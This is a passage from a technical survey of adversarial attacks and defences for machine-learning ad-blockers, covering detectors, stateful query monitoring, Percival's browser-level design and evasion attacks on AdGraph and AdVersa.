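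### Attackers who control only one region

Some guarantees hold against any change confined to one region of the image. Levine and Feizi (2020) had a network classify narrow strips of an image separately and counted the votes. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide, and the network sees one strip of 25 columns starting at each column, wrapping around at the edge. An attacker who controls a region 50 columns wide can affect at most 50 + 25 − 1 = 74 of the 224 strips. If at least 187 strips vote "ad", the attacker can't overturn the result. Classifying one image this way takes 224 runs of the network, or about 2.5 seconds at Percival's speed.

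For object detectors, ObjectSeeker (Xiang and colleagues, 2023) blanks out everything on one side of a line, runs the detector on what remains, and repeats this for both sides of many lines. If one of the lines separates an ad from the attacker's region, one run will include the whole ad and no altered pixels. Combining the detections from all runs then guarantees that the ad is found, provided the detector recognises it on the partial page. This would protect against the perturbed strip below the BBC's ads. But the detector of Tramèr and colleagues relies heavily on page layout, so it might miss ads on a half-blank page. With ten horizontal and ten vertical lines, it would also have to run 40 times, which would take 26 seconds.

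Few of an ad-blocker's opponents are limited in the way these guarantees require. In a frame-based design such as Percival, the advertiser controls the whole image. In a screenshot, an ad network controls only its own frames, but those frames contain the ads the detector has to find, so a guarantee would have to rely on the surrounding page. A publisher can alter every pixel of the screenshot with a transparent overlay.

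Ordinary users can alter only their own posts, but they aim to get someone else's post blocked. Combining all the detections makes this easier, because a false detection on any partial page is enough. To prevent it, the ad-blocker would have to block only content that the detector finds on every partial page showing it. A publisher could then hide an ad by fooling the detector on just one of those pages.

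## Detecting the attack or hiding the classifier

The defences so far try to make the classifier label perturbed pictures correctly. An ad-blocker could instead try to detect the perturbation or hide its classifier from attackers.

### What to do with a suspicious picture

Tramèr and colleagues object that detecting an attack doesn't help an ad-blocker determine whether a picture is a disguised ad or a honeypot. Many programs can reject a suspicious input. For example, a phone that fails to recognise a face can ask for a passcode. But an ad-blocker can only hide the picture or show it.

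The ad-blocker could hide every picture the detector flags, show them all, or reverse the classifier's answer on each one. Kim and colleagues reversed the answer when they adapted MagNet to ads, because an ad classifier has only two labels, so the other label must be right if the first is wrong. The table shows how each rule treats four kinds of picture, assuming the detector flags them all.

| Picture | Classifier's answer | Hide it | Show it | Reverse the answer |
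|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised ad | Not an ad | Correct | Ad gets through | Correct |
| Honeypot | Ad | Honeypot works | Correct | Correct |
| Ad that the classifier recognises | Ad | Correct | Ad gets through | Ad gets through |
| Harmless picture that the classifier recognises | Not an ad | Picture disappears | Correct | Picture disappears |

Reversing the answer is the only rule that handles both disguised ads and honeypots correctly. But it fails when the classifier was right all along, and an attacker can bring that about on purpose. An ad network would leave its ad recognisable and look for a perturbation that sets off the detector:

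minimise over δ: max(0, T − D(x + δ)) + c · max(0, −F(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

D is the detector's reading, T is the threshold at which it fires, F is the classifier's score for "ad" minus its score for "not an ad", and c balances the two terms. The sum reaches zero when the detector fires and the classifier still labels the image an ad. The ad-blocker then reverses the classifier's correct answer and shows the ad. A publisher could also make a honeypot by doing the same with a harmless picture.

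Random noise might even be enough against MagNet. Kim and colleagues trained their autoencoder to remove noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels. If it removes an attacker's noise, its output differs from its input by roughly that noise, which raises the reconstruction error that the detector measures. Faint noise usually doesn't change the classifier's output, so the image would still be classified as an ad. Whether invisible noise would suffice depends on the detector's threshold. This is a prediction from how the detection rule works, because Kim and colleagues did not test such an attack.

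The simpler rules are open to similar abuse. If the ad-blocker shows whatever the detector flags, any ad that sets off the detector gets through. If it hides whatever the detector flags, any harmless picture that sets off the detector becomes a honeypot. Hiding flagged pictures is less risky for a browser with built-in blocking, but a publisher could still make all its news photographs set off the detector, which would break the site for people who block ads.

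Detectors also make mistakes when there is no attack. Suppose a page has 100 pictures, 16 of them ads, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the ads and 5% of the harmless pictures. Hiding flagged pictures removes about four harmless ones, and showing them lets about one ad through. Reversing the classifier's answer for flagged pictures causes both kinds of error.

To avoid all these problems, a detector would have to fire exactly when the classifier is wrong. Because there are only two labels, reversing the classifier's answer whenever the detector fired would then always give the correct label. Building such a detector would therefore be as hard as building a perfect ad classifier.

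### Ten detectors from 2017 and two from 2026

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and found that all ten failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. Some were neural networks trained to recognise attacks. Others used statistical tests, or checked how blurring or random changes affected the classifier's output.

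One of their attacks treats the detector as an extra class. For an ad-blocker, the system would have three scores: "ad", "not an ad" and "attack". The third score is

S_attack = (D(x) + 1) · max(S_ad, S_not-ad),

where D is now scaled to be positive when the detector fires. If the larger of the ordinary scores is positive, "attack" has the highest score exactly when the detector fires. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack until "not an ad" has the highest of the three scores, which fools the classifier and evades the detector at the same time. One detector caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits by someone unaware of it. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, and the average perturbation (ℓ2 norm) grew only from 2.05 to 2.31.

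Another detector relied on a peculiarity of its test images rather than any general property of attacks. The edges of the digit pictures are almost always pure black, and ordinary attacks had changed those pixels slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. A developer who tests a detector on ads with plain white backgrounds could be misled in the same way.

The attacks did not always work at first. When Carlini and Wagner first ran an adaptive attack on a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network, it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They found that their loss function was badly scaled and replaced it. A developer who had stopped at the first attempt might have reported that the defence was fairly robust.

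Newer detectors do better when their training includes adaptive attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, on images made to fool both the classifier and the verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. They compared it with four simpler detectors and attacked each one directly. The table shows how often images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten categories.

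| Detector and perturbation budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simpler detectors, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98–100% | 97–99% | about 100% |
| Verifier, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier, ℓ2 of 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

The verifier had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, which helps explain why it failed against ℓ2 attacks on the first two datasets. The relative size of the attack budgets also matters. On 32 by 32 images, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the ℓ2 attack could make much larger changes. On STL-10's usual 96 by 96 images, the same change has a length of about 5.2, so the ℓ2 budget was tighter.

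Nearly all the benefit came from adversarial training. Without it, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier. An ad-blocker would also gain little from keeping two networks. It has only two labels, so any probability the verifier doesn't assign to the classifier's answer goes to the other one. The ad-blocker could therefore drop the classifier and use the verifier alone, which would amount to ordinary adversarial training.

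*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also describes a detector that compares an image with many text descriptions. Its AUC is the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, and guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was about 99% against a standard attack, but 82% when the attacker took the detector into account. The detector needed 13 to 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre chip, which is longer than Percival's whole network takes.

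### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general link between the two tasks. Suppose a system can answer "ad", "not an ad" or "rejected". It is robust on a picture x with budget ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every perturbed version within ε, either rejects it or classifies it correctly. Anyone who has such a system can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust with a budget of ε/2. Given a picture x̂, which may be perturbed, the classifier works as follows:

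1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the answer for that picture.

Suppose x̂ lies within ε/2 of the clean picture x. The search must succeed, because x is within the search radius and the system accepts it. The search may find a different picture x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. Any answer the system gives for x′ is therefore correct.

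For example, a detector that withstood every change of up to 4/255 would yield a classifier that withstood 2/255, the budget that defeated Percival. That classifier would also solve the ad-blocker's dilemma over flagged pictures, but only for changes half as large. However, searching every picture within ε/2 could take impossibly long, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for which no equally fast classifier exists. A classifier built this way also doesn't protect against a honeypot that a publisher made from scratch, since there may be no correctly classified picture nearby.

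Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to check whether claims are plausible. One detector reportedly kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 2.9. This would imply a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Researchers had little reason to think that extra computing time when classifying could produce such an advance, so the reported results were probably too high. Most of the developers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks.

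The 2026 verifier passes this check because its results are more modest. On CIFAR-10, attacks bypass it 57% of the time, it rejects 5.6% of clean images, and the classifier has a 7% error rate. These add up to about 70%, which leaves at least 30% robust accuracy at 8/255 against the attacks tested. That implies a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best comparable classifier in 2021 already had about 79%.

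### An installed copy as a test bench

A developer might try to hide the classifier by scrambling the ad-blocker's code, so that nobody can easily find the weights or compute a gradient. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop black-box attacks, which need only the ad-blocker's answers. An advertiser can install the ad-blocker, put a picture on a private page and see whether it disappears. A simple attack of this kind has three steps:

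1. Start with any picture that the ad-blocker shows, such as random noise.
2. Blend it gradually with the ad, and stop just before the ad-blocker would hide the result.
3. Try small random changes, and keep those that bring the picture closer to the ad without making it disappear.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that attackers who see only the final answer often need up to tens of thousands of queries. At Percival's speed, 20,000 queries take less than four minutes. They cost nothing, and the developer never learns of them.

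An attacker can also train a substitute network on the ad-blocker's outputs, use the substitute's gradients to create adversarial examples, and try them on the ad-blocker. Hiding a detector's weights gives little protection against this. Carlini and Wagner split a set of handwritten digits in half between an attacker and a defender, and each trained a network with the same built-in detector. Attacks on the attacker's network fooled the defender's 98% of the time. The perturbations were only 4% larger than those needed to transfer between networks without a detector.

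### Classifying on a server

If the ad-blocker sends pictures to a server, attackers can no longer study the classifier on their own machines. The server can also check for series of queries that look like an attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed such detection, but combined it with a separate defence against transfer attacks, because an attacker who works on a substitute network sends no suspicious queries. A substitute for an ad classifier is easy to train because filter lists provide ready-made labels.

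Blacklight, one of the best-known systems of this kind, rounds an image's pixel values, turns segments of the image into short codes called hashes, and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. If a new query's fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one from any account, Blacklight refuses to answer. It stopped every attack in its developers' tests. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) then presented an attack that uses these refusals. It first sends queries to find how different two images must be to avoid a refusal, then makes its later queries just different enough. Against Blacklight and three similar defences, this raised the success rate of the best attacks to nearly 100%, from almost zero against the strongest defence.

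Two attacks reported in 2026 get past Blacklight. One is the randomised version of the attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, although Blacklight caught rival attacks 95 to 100% of the time. The other is a simple attack by Lee and colleagues, who then built a new defence. It looks for similar queries and checks whether the classifier's probabilities follow a pattern over time, since each step of an attack depends on earlier answers. It detected up to 100% of attacks with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 42% for an earlier defence, and it withstood the method of Feng and colleagues.

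These defences don't work on an installed ad-blocker. The defence by Lee and colleagues depends on keeping random numbers hidden from the attacker, who could read them on his own machine. Blacklight's records would also be on that machine, and he could delete them after every query. Its developers calculated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker had to wait for a server to clear the records each day.

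Even on a server, monitoring for attacks is difficult because ad-blocking normally produces similar queries. Thousands of people see the same ad in slightly different sizes, and someone scrolling down a page produces a series of nearly identical screenshots. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that such defences must trade missed attacks against false alarms. If the server refuses to classify a picture, the ad-blocker must again decide whether to show it without a classification.

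A publisher could also use its visitors to run the attack. It could show each visitor a slightly different picture and have a script report whether the ad-blocker removed it. The queries would then come from ordinary users, and banning their accounts would punish the people the ad-blocker is meant to serve. This is an inference from how honeypots work, and it applies only where scripts can detect the removal.

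Sending screenshots to a server for classification would reduce users' privacy. A screenshot can contain private messages, medical results or a bank balance, and a steady stream of them amounts to a detailed browsing history. Tramèr and colleagues raised a related concern about Sentinel, which collected users' Facebook feeds for training. A released network might leak parts of its training data. Sending only the pictures on a page would reveal less, but they can include private photographs.

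Uploading also takes time. At 10 megabits per second, a 500 KB screenshot takes 0.4 seconds to upload, before the server starts processing it. A hundred pictures compressed to 15 KB each would take 1.2 seconds. The server could save time by storing its answer for each ad and reusing it for other users, which might even make slow defences such as purification practical. But an ad network could change a few pixels for every visitor, and the server would then have to recognise near-copies or classify each one afresh.

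## Controlling what the classifier sees, and adding other signals

Developers can also leave the classifier as it is and change the system around it. They can choose where in the browser the ad-blocker reads images, so that fewer people can tamper with them. They can also use evidence other than an ad's appearance.

### Reading images before the browser assembles the page

A browser decodes each image file into pixels, works out where everything goes, and draws the parts on top of one another. A screenshot shows the finished page, so a publisher can change any pixel of it. Percival instead reads each image straight after decoding. Din and colleagues chose this point because every image file has to pass through it, whatever its format and whether an image tag, a script or a styling rule loads it.

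This makes transparent overlays useless against Percival. The overlay is a separate image, and the browser combines it with the ad only after Percival has read the ad's pixels. The overlay that hid every ad from the page-based detector would therefore not change any value that Percival's network receives, and optimising it further would not help the publisher.

A page-based ad-blocker could search the page's code for large transparent layers and ignore them, but a publisher could still perturb the background beside an ad. A frame-based ad-blocker that takes screenshots of iframes is also vulnerable to overlays, because they cover the iframes. Extensions can take such screenshots, but they can't reach the stage at which Percival works. Din and colleagues had to modify the browser to build Percival, so working at that stage is mainly an option for browser makers.

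### One user's picture and another user's post

A perturbed picture can make a page-based ad-blocker hide someone else's post. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, Jerry uploads such a picture to Facebook. When someone with a page-based ad-blocker has both Jerry's and Tom's posts on screen, the detector draws a box around Tom's harmless post and the ad-blocker hides it.

To make the picture, Jerry picks a box b that covers Tom's post and raises the detector's confidence in it:

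maximise over δ: conf_b(x ⊙ δ),

where x is the screenshot and x ⊙ δ is the same screenshot with the perturbation applied only to Jerry's picture. The ad-blocker hides Tom's post once the confidence passes the detection threshold.

The attack works because the detector uses the whole image to place each box, which also makes it faster and more accurate. Tramèr and colleagues consider this a weakness of any object detector applied to web pages, because such detectors ignore the boundaries that the browser enforces between different people's content.

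Tramèr and colleagues give no success rate for the attack. Jerry wouldn't know which posts other people see next to his, but he could optimise his picture over many sample feeds to affect whatever appears directly below it, much as the universal perturbations work on unseen pages. A developer could prevent the attack by cutting the screenshot along the borders between posts and classifying each piece separately. But the ad-blocker would need the page's code to find those borders, and it would lose the layout clues that their detector relies on.

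Din and colleagues dispute that Percival has this weakness. They say Tramèr and colleagues claimed that one perturbed picture made Percival block another, harmless one. According to Din and colleagues, one of the two supposedly harmless pictures was not harmless, and the other was blank white space. When they used ordinary stock photographs instead, Percival displayed both.

Tramèr and colleagues don't make the disputed claim in the 2019 version of their paper. They describe the blocked pictures as boxes the attackers had perturbed, which makes them honeypots. Din and colleagues are right that Jerry's picture can't affect Percival's classification of Tom's, since the network receives one picture at a time. But their test with stock photographs doesn't address honeypots, because a publisher can use a blank box.

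### What Percival still misses

Percival's position in the browser doesn't protect it from changes to the ad itself. An ad network controls the image file, so any perturbation it adds is already in the image when the browser decodes it.

An ad network can also avoid the classifier by using a canvas, an area of a page on which a script can draw. Percival inspects image files that a script loads onto a canvas, but it doesn't block a picture that the script draws pixel by pixel. The network could therefore send the ad as a list of colour values for a script to paint, and wouldn't need to perturb it. Percival could be extended to classify the finished canvas, but an animated canvas may change 60 times a second, and each classification takes 11 milliseconds.

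When an ad consists of text on top of a picture, Percival removes only the picture. Din and colleagues say this is rare and suggest training the network on the text parts of ads as well, or remembering which page element contained a blocked picture and hiding the whole element on the next visit. The second remedy could bring back cross-user blocking. If the element also contained other people's comments, someone could post a honeypot picture among them, and the ad-blocker would later hide the whole thread. Percival never examines ads made only of text and coloured boxes, because they contain no image file.

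### Scrambled code and split images

Element-based ad-blockers depend on the page's code to find pictures and labels, so a publisher can hide an ad from them without changing how it looks. For example, a page can disguise the word "Sponsored" by storing each letter in a separate element, mixing in extra letters, and using styling rules to hide the extras. Readers still see the usual label, but a program searching the code finds a meaningless string. Tramèr and colleagues report that Facebook regularly evaded both Ad-Highlighter and uBlock, a popular list-based ad-blocker, with such tricks.

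Pictures can be scattered in the same way. Google's AdChoices logo consists of two separate drawings, which an ad-blocker has to put together before it can compare them with a template. A publisher can also store a label far from its ad in the code and use styling rules to place them side by side on the screen, so that the ad-blocker finds the label but removes the wrong part of the page.

Publishers can also overload the ad-blocker with dummy images. With text recognition switched on, Ad-Highlighter would take about 100 seconds to process 1,000 of them. An ad-blocker could skip images that look unimportant, but publishers could then disguise ads as such images.

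Tramèr and colleagues argue that frame-based and page-based ad-blockers avoid these problems because they classify what the browser has drawn. This is true of ad-blockers that classify screenshots, but Percival classifies image files before the browser crops or assembles them. An ad network could cut a 300-by-250-pixel ad into 12 tiles of about 75 by 84 pixels and display them edge to edge. Percival would ignore every tile because each would be below its minimum size. An ad network could also store the ad with inverted colours and add a styling rule that inverts them back, so that the visitor would see the normal ad but Percival would classify the inverted one.

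Nobody seems to have tested these tricks on Percival, but they follow from its design. Reading images early stops the publisher from tampering with the classifier's input through the page, but the tricks show its drawback, which is that the classifier may receive something quite different from what the visitor sees.

The table compares what each party can do to the classifier's input.

| Party | Element-based (Ad-Highlighter) | Frame-based (Percival) | Page-based (screenshots) |
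|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Can scramble its own labels and add honeypots | Can add honeypots, but can't alter ads from another company | Can alter every pixel with an overlay |
| Ad network | Controls the AdChoices logo and the code around it | Controls the whole image and how the page stores it | Controls only the area of its ads |
| Advertiser | Has little influence, since the ad network adds the logo | Controls the whole image | Controls only the picture in the ad |
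| Ordinary user | Might get a surrounding iframe blocked by posting a copy of the logo | Can get only their own pictures blocked | Can get other people's posts blocked |

Percival therefore gives publishers and ordinary users much less influence than a page-based design does, but gives ad networks and advertisers more. A company such as Facebook, which is both a publisher and an ad network, loses little influence.

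### Adding a filter list

Din and colleagues suggest running Percival behind a filter list to catch ads that the list misses, so an ad has to get past both. Tramèr and colleagues object that the combination inherits the weaknesses of both. They are right about honeypots, because a publisher needs to trigger only one of the two.

Adding a filter list to a visual classifier makes evasion harder, but less so than adding a second visual classifier, because an ad network can move an ad to a new address and perturb its pixels without one change interfering with the other. Filter lists can also be evaded in other ways. *Local Frames* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to bypass content blockers by exploiting frames that inherit the identity of the page that created them.

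A filter list helps mainly because people maintain it. A volunteer can recognise an ad that has been perturbed to fool Percival and write a rule that blocks its address, which works however the picture is perturbed. But this takes time, and it fails when ads come from the same address as the rest of the page, as on Facebook, where visual ad-blockers were meant to help.

The classifier could instead help write the filter list. Din and colleagues suggest running Percival in a crawler that looks for ads the list has missed. Tramèr and colleagues reply that ad networks would still attack the classifier to delay discovery of new ads. However, the developer would not have to release the network, so attackers would lose white-box access. The crawler could also run slow defences such as purification, and volunteers could reject rules that came from honeypots. Attackers could still try transfer attacks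 or show the crawler a different page, and users would gain no protection from ads that no list rule can target.

### Classifiers that read the page's code

Some ad-blockers apply machine learning to the page's code instead of its appearance. AdGraph, the best known, records which page elements, scripts and network requests led to which others. It describes each request by 65 features, such as the length of its address and the number of elements on the page, and a classifier uses them to predict whether the request is for an ad.

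Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Eluding ML-based Adblockers With Actionable Adversarial Examples*, built an attack on AdGraph called A4. They assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the features and can ask AdGraph for its answers, but doesn't have the classifier itself. AdGraph's classifier has no gradient, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. The imitation agreed with AdGraph on 90% of requests. A4 then repeats four steps:

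1. Run PGD on the imitation to find feature values that make the ad request look harmless.
2. Correct impossible values. A count must be a whole number, for example, and may only rise, because removing elements could break the page.
3. Write the changes into the page by adding invisible elements and altering the request's address, then measure all the features again, since each change can affect several of them.
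4. Check the result on AdGraph, and start another round if it still blocks the ad.

A4 evaded AdGraph on 81% of the 2,000 ad requests tested. Random changes and a single round of A4 each succeeded 33% of the time, so most of the gain came from repeating the steps. A4 is adaptive in the sense that it keeps adjusting the page in response to AdGraph's output. Its changes also aren't limited by visibility, as pixel changes are, because visitors can't see the elements it adds. Four students compared 100 altered pages with the originals and found no difference on 92 and minor faults on the other eight.

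The 81% success rate applies only to ad requests written directly into the page, which make up about 60% of those that AdGraph detects. If AdGraph blocked all the others, A4 would get about half of all ads through. The attack took an average of 882 seconds per request, and advertisers would have to set up their servers to handle the altered addresses. Changes to the page's structure alone, which a publisher can make without advertisers' help, worked 59% of the time.

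In *You Only Perturb Once*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed most of the computation needed for an attack by using a universal perturbation called YOPO. It takes 32 seconds to create, and attackers can then apply the same changes to ad requests on many pages. It evaded AdGraph 92% of the time and a later classifier, AdFlush, 62% of the time. It also evaded PageGraph, which combines features of the page's code with the output of an image classifier, 86% of the time. The changes they describe affect the page's structure, addresses and scripts, so the image classifier apparently gave little protection even when the images were not perturbed.

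WebGraph, another system that YOPO attacked, looks at what requests do, such as storing an identifier in the browser. *AdVersa* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that this reduced attackers' success from nearly 100% to about 8%. That test assumed that attackers could not easily change such behaviour. When Shin and colleagues let attackers add scripts that changed it, success rose to 72%. Changes to the training data reduced YOPO's success rates on the four systems to between 40% and 65%.

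### AdVersa

Lim and colleagues presented their classifier, AdVersa, in April 2026. They cite evasion rates of 57% to 92% for earlier systems and describe AdVersa as twice as robust. It relies mainly on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that language models compute from a request's address and the code of its scripts. Like AdGraph, it does not use the ad's image.

Lim and colleagues tested it with YOPO. The table shows the highest success rate among three versions of the attack, which differ in how heavily they penalise each kind of change. In the last column, the attack could also alter address embeddings.

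| Attack budget | AdGraph | WebGraph | AdFlush | AdVersa | AdVersa, addresses altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.2% | 32.7% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 64.6% | 42.4% | 28.4% | 17.7% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 59.4% | 44.4% | 27.1% | 18.9% | 19.9% |
| 40 | 64.8% | 35.7% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 24.7% |

Compared with AdFlush, the best earlier system, AdVersa cut the attack success rate by more than half only at the smallest budget. At the largest budget, it cut the rate by about a quarter.

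The attack also fails a basic check for a weak evaluation, because its success sometimes fell when the budget grew. An attacker with more budget can always reuse the smaller perturbation, so the attack must have missed perturbations that work. Its success against WebGraph fell when the budget doubled from 20 to 40, and in one version of the attack, success against AdVersa itself fell from 9.4% to 1.1% when the budget doubled from 5 to 10.

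These rates also understate how many ads got through. Lim and colleagues count wrong answers on all the requests they tested, and judging by their accuracy figures, only about a third of those were ads. They also report the fall in recall, the share of ads that a system blocks. In one version of the attack with the largest budget, AdVersa's recall fell 67 points from 98%, so it missed about 69% of ads, while AdFlush missed about 95%. The recall figures may contain errors, because one of the falls listed for AdGraph is larger than its recall before the attack, which is impossible.

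The attackers were only partly adaptive. Lim and colleagues reused an existing attack that relies on an imitation of the classifier, even though AdVersa runs on the user's machine, where an attacker could read its weights. They also assumed nobody could alter the embeddings of scripts. To support this, they calculated an embedding that would evade AdVersa and tried to turn it back into a working tracking script. The resulting code was broken, and once they repaired it, AdVersa detected it again.

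An attacker could avoid working backwards from an embedding by using a program that renames variables or adds unused code to a working script, computes the new embedding after each change, and keeps the changes that make AdVersa less likely to block the script. A4 already searches this way with page elements, but Lim and colleagues did not try such a search on scripts.
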